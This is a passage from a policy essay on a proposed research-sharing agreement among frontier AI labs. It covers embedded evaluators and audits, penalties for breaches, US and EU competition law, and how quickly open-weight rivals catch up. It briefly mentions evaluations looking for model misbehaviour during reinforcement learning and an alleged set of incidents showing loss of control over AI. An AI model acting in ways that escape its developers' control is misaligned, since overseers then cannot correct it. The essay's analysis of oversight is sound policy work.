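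In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that a team of six can't audit a frontier lab, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's company sells security services, so he has some interest in larger audits, but he is probably right that six people can examine only a sample of the lab's work.

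Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture, which is less clearly independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. A pool could adopt that rule and pay the auditors from a common fund, so that no lab could dismiss its own auditors.

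OpenAI moved more slowly and gave less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

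According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that there were not yet standards for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

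Employees may still be wary of talking to auditors. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to report a breach. A pool should therefore protect employees who speak to its auditors and specify what they may disclose.

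Evaluators also need freedom to publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Apollo's new terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

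A pool could use that last term by treating an unexplained refusal as a breach. Otherwise Lab B could avoid a bad finding by withholding the evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that these evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. Under a sharing agreement, a bad finding could stop the next delivery of research.

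Time also limits what auditors can find. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. A longer stay would help, but auditors of a large lab will probably still have to rely on AI tools, possibly ones built by that lab.

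None of these evaluators has the job of finding discoveries that a lab has hidden from its rivals. Anthropic says it can't share details of training publicly, and OpenAI's exception for intellectual property could cover the evidence that would expose a hidden training method. Embedded evaluators may soon be able to check whether Lab B is neglecting its duties, but checking whether Lab A is hiding discoveries would require an auditor with a different assignment and even more access.

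### The White House Accord and audit laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

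A pool could build on the accord's auditors, but the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find. It also doesn't limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from racing as before. OpenAI says its four evaluators partly fulfill the accord. The deadline for hiring auditors had not passed in early December.

The text of the accord allows that its steps might later become law, and some states have already legislated. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company can break the law by ignoring its own published promise. But the company writes the framework and may revise it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the $150 million that Lab B gained by cheating in the example.

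Illinois will go further by requiring outside audits from 2028. A lab can't drop a legal duty when a rival gets close. If the audits covered a pool's own conditions, they would also save the pool some of the cost of checking its members. Until the audits begin, a pool would have to rely mostly on contracts.

Courts can also force a company to produce evidence that an evaluator could only ask for. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, and the case could take years, but it might reveal more about OpenAI's internal conduct than a six-week visit.

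### Whether labs have kept their promises

The record of voluntary promises is mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* used public information to score 16 companies on promises they made from 2023 onward. The average score was 53% overall and only 17% for protecting model weights. Some companies may have had good security that they didn't describe publicly, so the scores partly measure openness. That secrecy would also make breaches harder to detect, because outsiders could not tell these companies from ones with poor security.

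At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve such policies, all of which allow changes.

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received it.

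In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its best-known promise, an unconditional pledge to pause. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said governments had done less than it had hoped.

That reasoning is plausible, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November though it had no duty to. Yet rivals could not have relied on the original promise, because the company that made it could withdraw it as soon as keeping it seemed to be against its interests. A sharing agreement would partly address both problems, because it would bind several labs at once and none could change its duties alone.

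A lab can deliver less than it promised without withdrawing the promise. In September, Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the actual programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, and hopes OpenAI will treat it as a step towards full access. The programme is only a few weeks old, so this may yet happen.

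Labs in a pool would probably revise their commitments or interpret them narrowly more often than they would openly defy them. If Lab B admitted auditors but chose whom they could interview, Lab A might find it hard to show that Lab B had broken a commitment.

### Choosing a remedy

Suspension is the quickest remedy, because the other labs only have to stop sending research. Deciding how long it should last is difficult. In the example where the pool lasts forever, a one-year suspension costs Lab B $160 million, which deters cheating only if the chance of detection is at least 94%. A three-year suspension costs $390 million and deters cheating if the chance is at least 38%.

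Permanent expulsion, the penalty closest to the grim trigger, is the strongest deterrent but is harsh if the auditor makes a mistake. If auditors wrongly accused an honest lab 5% of the time, the risk of expulsion would cost that lab about $40 million a year, a fifth of what it gains from membership. Longer suspensions for repeated or deliberate breaches seem a reasonable compromise. Whatever the penalty, the other labs should keep sending the punished lab warnings and most safety research.

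A deposit helps most when future sharing is worth little. Suppose the race has a 60% chance of ending each year and auditors catch half of all breaches. To be deterred, Lab B must then stand to lose more than $300 million, and future sharing provides only $94 million of that. A $210 million deposit would make up the difference. Small labs couldn't afford that much, but the pool could set deposits according to revenue. A deposit would also help deter a leader from hiding its discoveries, which suspension mostly doesn't.

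Damages are less useful because the loss from a missed safety duty is hard to measure. The contract could set a sum in advance, but American courts generally won't enforce one that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A sum large enough to deter cheating may exceed that estimate. If auditors catch only half of all breaches, the payment has to be at least twice the gain from cheating, regardless of how much Lab A lost.

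Arbitration can decide who broke the agreement, and the other remedies depend on that decision. The labs could choose arbitrators who understand AI and keep their secrets out of a public courtroom. Some arbitration bodies can also appoint an emergency arbitrator to order temporary measures within a few weeks. That is still slow if a dangerous model is about to be released, so the auditor should be able to suspend deliveries of research at once, and the arbitrator can decide afterwards whether to restore them. The labs shouldn't have that power themselves, because each would gain from a competitor's suspension.

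A trade secret suit is the main way to stop Lab B from using a method after it has lost permission. American courts can order Lab B to stop and, if it acted wilfully, add up to twice the ordinary damages on top of them. In the best-known recent example, Waymo sued Uber over self-driving car technology in February 2017 and settled a year later for Uber shares worth about $245 million. Waymo had evidence that a former engineer had downloaded thousands of files before he left. Lab A would have no such evidence, because it would have given Lab B the files itself.

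During the year it would take Lab A to win, other labs might find the method, and Lab B might train two more models with it. The suit would therefore be more useful as a threat to back up the deposit and the suspension than as the pool's first response.

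## Would competition law allow it?

The pool's strongest penalties also create its main legal risks. When Labs A and C stop sending research to Lab B, or all three agree not to release a model that fails a test, competitors are jointly deciding who gets a valuable input and what reaches the market, which competition law often forbids. The legal risk depends on how the labs word each clause and who agrees with whom.

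### Bans and balancing

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts don't read this literally. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se, which means no justification can make them legal. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

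A rule-of-reason case has three steps. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by slowing innovation, and most plaintiffs fail at this step. The labs then have to show a benefit to competition, such as cheaper training that keeps a weak rival in the market. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the labs could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

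Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. Labs that cost their customers $200 million would therefore owe $600 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one lab. The Justice Department can also seek injunctions or, in the worst cases, prosecute. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty contains a similar prohibition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

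### Why one lab's offer is safer than a pact

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so when Anthropic delayed a training run by itself in November, there was no agreement with a rival to challenge. American courts also rarely make a company share its discoveries with competitors. Lab A could therefore keep its training method secret, and a licence that requires audits gives Labs B and C an option they didn't have. The licence is a contract, so Section 1 does apply to it, but a court would very probably judge it under the rule of reason, and Lab B would struggle to show that the offer had harmed competition.

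Lab A could weaken its legal position by asking for too much. If it requires audits only of models that Lab B trains with the method, the condition covers only models that Lab A helped make possible. If it requires audits of all Lab B's models, as nuclear suppliers require inspection of all a buyer's facilities, the condition also covers models made without Lab A's help, and Lab A would have to explain why it needed this. Its best answer is that an auditor who sees only some of the models can't tell whether Lab B used the method in the others.

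Separate licences can also amount to an agreement among competitors. Before opening its e-book store in 2010, Apple signed separate contracts with five large publishers. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that Apple had organised a conspiracy among them to raise prices, partly because it had assured publishers that they would not be acting alone. Bova and colleagues' rule that nobody is bound until everybody has signed gives labs the same assurance. The rule is useful for safety, but it makes each lab's promise depend on its rivals' promises.

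The distinction between one company's decision and a joint one also matters for Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gives selected partners access to its Mythos model. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* summarises an April 2026 article which argued that the project could violate section 1, and that AI companies have overstated security risks before to justify restricting access. The section 1 argument seems fairly weak as long as Anthropic alone chooses its partners. It would be much stronger if Google and Microsoft, which are partners but also compete with Anthropic, could help decide which other AI developers got access.

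### Sharing the research

Courts usually accept that competitors can benefit customers by doing research together. But sharing research can also remove every company's reason to be first, and the Justice Department accused American carmakers of arranging this.

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to cars. In 1955 the members of the Automobile Manufacturers Association signed a cross-licence that let each of them use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. The agreement seemed to serve the public because any useful device could spread quickly to every company's cars.

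In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, including by agreeing to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted. In 1964, according to the complaint, they agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although they could have done so a year earlier. California then approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers fitted their own in time.

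The companies denied wrongdoing and settled that autumn without a trial, so no court decided whether the cross-licence was illegal by itself. The settlement required them to leave the cross-licence, offer the patents royalty-free to anyone who asked, and stop exchanging confidential research on pollution controls. The case is still a warning for the pool, because the companies' stated purpose was to reduce harm to the public.

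The best argument for sharing is that it could slow labs down. In Gan's model, labs that publish every discovery immediately slow down because none of them gains by arriving first. The Justice Department described much the same effect in pollution controls and called it a conspiracy. Slower progress on pollution controls left people breathing dirtier air, while slower progress on AI might give safety researchers more time, but a plaintiff could describe both as lost innovation.

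The invented pool's six-month delay before sharing would help in court because it leaves each lab some reward for its own research, but that reward also gives the labs more reason to keep racing. The labs could also reduce their legal risk by never exchanging prices, customer information or launch dates, and by letting members do research alone or with outsiders. A neutral engineer should report the percentage of computing power that a method saves rather than what Lab A spends, because rivals could use Lab A's costs to predict its prices.

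### Excluding a lab that refuses audits

In 1945 the Associated Press (AP) was a news cooperative with about 1,200 member newspapers. Members shared their news with one another and could not sell it to non-members. A newspaper could usually join easily unless it competed with an existing member. If that member objected, the applicant had to pay a large sum and win a majority vote of the members.

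In *Associated Press v. United States*, the Supreme Court held these rules illegal, even though newspapers outside AP could buy news from other agencies. AP could still restrict membership, as long as it ignored how an applicant would affect competition with existing members.

The pool could therefore refuse Lab C for rejecting audits, but not for threatening Lab A's sales. Members should also remain free to license their own discoveries to outsiders. If they agreed to refuse the same outsiders, much as nuclear suppliers agree on minimum terms, their agreement would look a lot like AP's ban on selling news to non-members.

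*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned the American Gas Association's safety tests for gas appliances. Appliances that passed received a seal of approval. Radiant Burners, which made gas heaters, said the association had twice refused its burner a seal although the burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court decided only that the company could take its case to trial, but it held that refusing to supply the gas, if proved, would be an illegal boycott.

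Using an independent auditor with published criteria would address part of this objection. The refusal to supply gas is a separate problem. The pool could announce that Lab C had failed an audit and let customers decide how to respond, but its members should not agree to deny Lab C computing power. This could happen because Google both develops AI and rents out data centres.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) is more favourable to the pool. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court refused to presume that the expulsion was illegal. It reasoned that a cooperative needs rules to work, and that expulsion is likely to harm competition only if the cooperative has market power or controls something rivals need to compete effectively.

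This test is hard for the pool to pass because expulsion must harm the expelled lab to deter cheating. If Lab B could find the missing method itself within eighteen months, expulsion might be only a setback. But if the pool held most of the discoveries a frontier lab needed, a court could well decide that expelled labs had no fair chance to compete. It would help to offer membership on the same terms to any developer that passes the audit, and to give expelled labs written reasons and an appeal to arbitrators.

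### Delaying a release

The limits on releases carry the most legal risk. A lab that doesn't release a model sells less, so a plaintiff could call the limits an agreement to restrict output.

The labs would want to reply that releasing the model was dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried a similar defence in 1978 for a code of ethics that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). The labs can't win by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous, although that may be their real reason for the agreement.

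The labs would need to show a benefit to competition instead. They could argue that customers want tested models but can't judge safety themselves, and that Lab A would never have shared its method without the conditions. Lawyers call a restriction ancillary if it is reasonably necessary to a lawful joint project, and courts judge such restrictions under the rule of reason. The pool's security standard fits this description well, since it protects the shared research. The biological weapons test fits less well, because Lab A's method would work the same without it.

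The design of a pause also affects the risk. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a safety test, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Design | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate, because one lab's failure still stops the others |
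| The labs sign a joint agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |

In the invented pool, a failed test stops only the lab that failed, so its rivals can keep selling. This makes the pool easier to defend than any version in which one failure stops every lab. It would help a little more if each lab signed its own contract with the auditor. But Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties, also help to prove that the labs had an agreement.

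A shared limit on the speed of development, which greatly reduced the risk in Gan's scenario, would be much harder to defend because it would be hard to distinguish legally from a cartel's agreement to make fewer products.

The European Commission has already punished companies for agreeing on how well a technology should perform. Many diesel cars reduce nitrogen oxides by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and a larger tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. In July 2021 the Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 they had agreed on tank sizes, how far a car should travel between refills and how much AdBlue it would use. They had also removed one another's uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than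 the law required.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part. The Commission reduced the fines partly because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue and joint work on dosing software.

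The carmakers broke the law by agreeing not to compete above a legal minimum. The pool should therefore treat its audit as a minimum, leaving any member free to exceed it and to advertise doing so. Labs A and B would face a much greater legal risk if they also agreed not to spend more on safety than the auditor required. They should be careful even about telling each other how far they plan to exceed the auditor's requirements.

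### What protection the law offers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, requires courts to judge genuine joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, with interest and legal costs. The $600 million in the earlier example would fall to about $200 million.

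Much of the pool might not qualify for the Act's protection. The Act generally doesn't cover a duty to share inventions that partners made outside the joint project, and Lab A found its method before the pool existed. It also generally doesn't cover limits on how partners sell their own products, and the release conditions restrict each lab's own models. The labs would get more protection if they found the next method together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also concludes that the Act gives only partial protection to labs that want to slow development. A 2004 amendment protects organizations that develop standards, which might help the body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part.

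The labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. In 1997 it gave a favourable answer to companies that pooled patents for MPEG-2 video compression. An independent expert checked that the patents were essential, and anyone could obtain a licence on the same terms. A research pool with an independent auditor and open membership would resemble the MPEG-2 pool in both respects.

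However, a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that reviews often take months, which is too slow for urgent cooperation between researchers. The delay matters less for the pool, since negotiating it could easily take a year.

In Europe, a research block exemption automatically protects joint research between competitors whose combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign. To qualify, the agreement must give all partners full access to the results and avoid certain serious restrictions, such as most limits on output. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together would very probably exceed 25%. Their agreement could still be legal, but they would have to prove that it benefited consumers, imposed only necessary restrictions and left enough competition. Several smaller labs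 could more easily stay under the limit, but they would not have the leading lab's breakthrough to share.

American companies also used to have some general guidance. Under guidelines from 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department normally left a research collaboration alone if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacements. The comment period closed in May, but aicentral reported in July that the agencies had issued nothing new.

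Many of the comments asked for more clarity. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance on AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that the main harm comes from collaborations that never happen because companies are unsure of the law. It pointed to the 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only released models. a16z's *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), from a large venture capital firm, said unclear rules burden small companies most, because even a lawsuit they would win can ruin them.

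### Whether the labs need a waiver

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei asked in September for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's Lehane said his company saw no need for a waiver to cooperate on safety. The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Existing law leaves labs a good deal of room to discuss common tests and warnings without a waiver, but much less to discuss the limits on pace that Amodei had in mind.

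Within a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs have no leaked documents, but they argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk.

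The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, because companies that independently reach similar decisions don't violate section 1. Public support for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, though weeks of private talks between the companies may be stronger evidence. The plaintiffs would also have to show that slower development cost them money. They don't have to show that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't allege that. Even if they lose, the case gives company lawyers a reason to be wary of promises about the pace of development.

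Regulators have been unsympathetic to the request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He thought the companies were asking for barriers to entry, and said "that sure sounds like moat digging". But he isn't opposed to clearer rules, since aicentral quotes him criticising the withdrawal of the guidelines for leaving businesses "in the dark". According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, although Amodei had described his own request as narrow.

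Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) gives the suspicion an economic basis, arguing that a large company can afford permanent outside evaluators and so gains if governments force its rivals to admit them too. It compares this to an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists and bootleggers both wanted to ban the legal sale of alcohol, and says Amodei plays both parts. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

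This criticism is a good reason to distrust an exemption that lets the largest labs write the rules. It's less persuasive against exemptions in general, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. The rule would be harder to use against small rivals if outsiders chose the auditor and the audit fees rose with each lab's revenue.

The other side argues that legal uncertainty already prevents useful cooperation. Just Security gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify foreign distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. It's hard to know how much the law is the obstacle, since competitors also have commercial reasons to keep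 quiet. But the labs share an interest in stopping distillation, so their reluctance to discuss it is decent evidence that legal concerns are holding them back.

Just Security also draws on experience with cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain enough that Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year. Federal guidance can't stop a customer or a state from suing, but an exemption in law gives companies a defence in court.

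### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill with a similar exemption for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with listed risks, including theft by hostile countries, AI help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. It would also let them agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction.

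A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to reduce those risks. The government could still stop an arrangement likely to increase AI security risks overall. The clause on sharing information and assistance would not permit boycotts, price-fixing or the exchange of price information. The Just Security article supports the bill and considers abuse highly unlikely, but it is not a neutral source because its authors' organization advised the bill's sponsors.

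The bill would help with warnings and coordinated delays, but probably not with Lab A's offer. Recipients may use assistance under the bill only for security purposes, so Lab B could not use the method to train a commercial model. Sharing a capability advance would also have an obvious commercial purpose and might increase risk. The labs could try to put the release limits in one agreement, under the exemption, and the research in another. But a conditional deal has to link the two, and that link would make it hard to prove that either was only about security.

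The proposal could pass as its own bill or as part of the annual defence bill. The senators had filed an earlier version as an amendment to the defence bill on 13 July (Congressional Record, 2026). That version protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, while the later bill also protects the agreement to delay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured an exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. In September an unnamed source said that the defence bill contained their proposal, according to NDTV Profit.

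It was unclear in early December whether the exemption had survived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes negotiations over the defence bill as still under way, with much of the attention on AI chip exports. The separate bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### Guidance or an exemption

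In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically mixed panel of competition experts how the law should treat labs that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most would prefer not to exempt such agreements (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The most common answer was that existing law could handle them, but that guidance from the agencies would help. Several experts recommended business review letters or advisory opinions, and one stressed that the agencies should answer promptly.

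One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the Professional Engineers case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all, and warned that advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment. That expert still preferred agency guidance to legislation because it is easier to change. At least one panellist was open to an exemption. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and without vote counts, so the exact balance of opinion is unclear.

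Guidance would probably be enough for Lab A's licence and for a pool that shared research, admitted any lab that passed its audits and let each member set its own pace. It would not be enough for a joint limit on development, because customers could still sue regardless of the agencies' views. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at stated capability thresholds, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors, but he thinks one is unlikely soon. Under such a law, the labs could leave limits on development to the government and use their contract mainly to share research.

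## What about developers outside the agreement?

Some AI developers would stay out of a pool and catch up with its members anyway. Others might want to join but be unable to meet terms that the largest labs had written. Solving one problem can worsen the other. Keeping a pool's research secret for longer increases the benefit of joining, but also the harm to developers that can't join.

### How far behind outsiders are

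Many of the likely outsiders release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) make most of the strongest ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

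The lag is longer for some skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch's newest figure for cyber skills, from October 2026, is six to seven months. The two groups use different tests, so Epoch's figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

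The general figure of four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, presumably because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. In July, British and American government testers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to exploit known software flaws. It scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

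Labs in a pool would need to know how long a method stays exclusive, which is harder to measure. The published lags measure the time between the releases of two finished models, but the first lab would have discovered its method before its model's release. If it spent three months training a model with the method and one month testing it, a four-month lag would mean that outsiders matched the result eight months after the discovery. They might also match it without learning the method.

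scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, adds that these lags look backward. They measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, whereas the value of a secret depends on how long the followers will take to reach today's frontier. That is a forecast, and a few months' lead may also be worth more than it used to be. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind, but thought that more progress now happens in each month.

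### How methods spread

Researchers take what they know to their next job, and they talk to friends at other labs. California, where many American labs are based, generally won't enforce a contract that stops an employee from joining a competitor. A departing engineer who takes no files still remembers which approaches worked and which failed after months of work.

Outsiders can also rebuild a method from published papers or from the product itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Launching a product gives away part of a lab's secret, because knowing that something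 is possible can persuade a rival to put its best people on it.

Theft is a third route. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. Anthropic now requires some of its most sensitive training to run on computers with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But methods are harder to guard than model weights, because weights are a very large file that a security team can watch for anyone copying, while a training method may fit on a few pages. A stolen method would also help the thief with every later model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the protection of such secrets as an open research question.

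Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, spreads capabilities without revealing the methods behind them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. In its article, Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold. But outsiders can't distill a model that hasn't been released, so they couldn't use this method to copy a dangerous model that the pool held back.

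### How a short lag shrinks the reward

In the invented pool, Lab A's method saved $300 million on each large training run. Suppose Lab B starts such a run every ten months and its safety commitments cost $150 million in total. The method is then worth $30 million a month to Lab B, but Lab B gains from membership only until the date when it could have got the method without joining.

| Months until outsiders have the method | Lab B's saving if Lab A shares at once | Lab B's saving if Lab A shares after nine months |
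|---|---|---|
| 18 | $540 million | $270 million |
| 12 | $360 million | $90 million |
| 8 | $240 million | None |
| 4 | $120 million | None |

Lab B needs at least five months of exclusive use to cover the cost of its commitments. Since it would wait nine months for the method in the invented pool, it should join only if the method would otherwise stay secret for at least 14 months, which seems optimistic given the measured lags. Lab A would therefore have to share much sooner. It would give up less by doing so than it may appear, since it would lose its advantage within months anyway, but it could also ask for less in return. A pool that produced several discoveries a year would be more attractive, because Lab B's audits would cost about the same however many methods it received.

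Members keep some of their lead because outside developers have less computing power. According to Epoch's article, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. With Lab A's method, a lab with 100 units of computing power can do the work of 150, and a lab with 10 can do the work of 15, so a leak leaves the tenfold gap unchanged. The smaller lab also has to run its own training, which may take three months. Epoch's article concludes that copying and distillation together probably can't make up a tenfold difference.

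The pool could offer computing time as well as research to developers that are short of computing power. Computing time can't leak, and the lab that provides it can stop as soon as a member turns its auditor away. This offer would do less to persuade Lab C to join, because Lab C already has plenty of computing power and could use a leaked method at full scale.

The lag also limits how long members can hold back. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and Mynavi reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If pool members waited 90 days each generation and outsiders carried on at the same speed, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. Outsiders that rely on copying would slow down too, so the lead should last longer.

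Even a temporary delay can be useful. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping the government testers with attacks, so outsiders may soon offer what the pool's members hold back. But UK AISI describes the lag as a short window for defenders to prepare. If members used those months to give hospitals and software companies early access, as Project Glasswing does, an attacker with a downloaded model would find fewer flaws to exploit.

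### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

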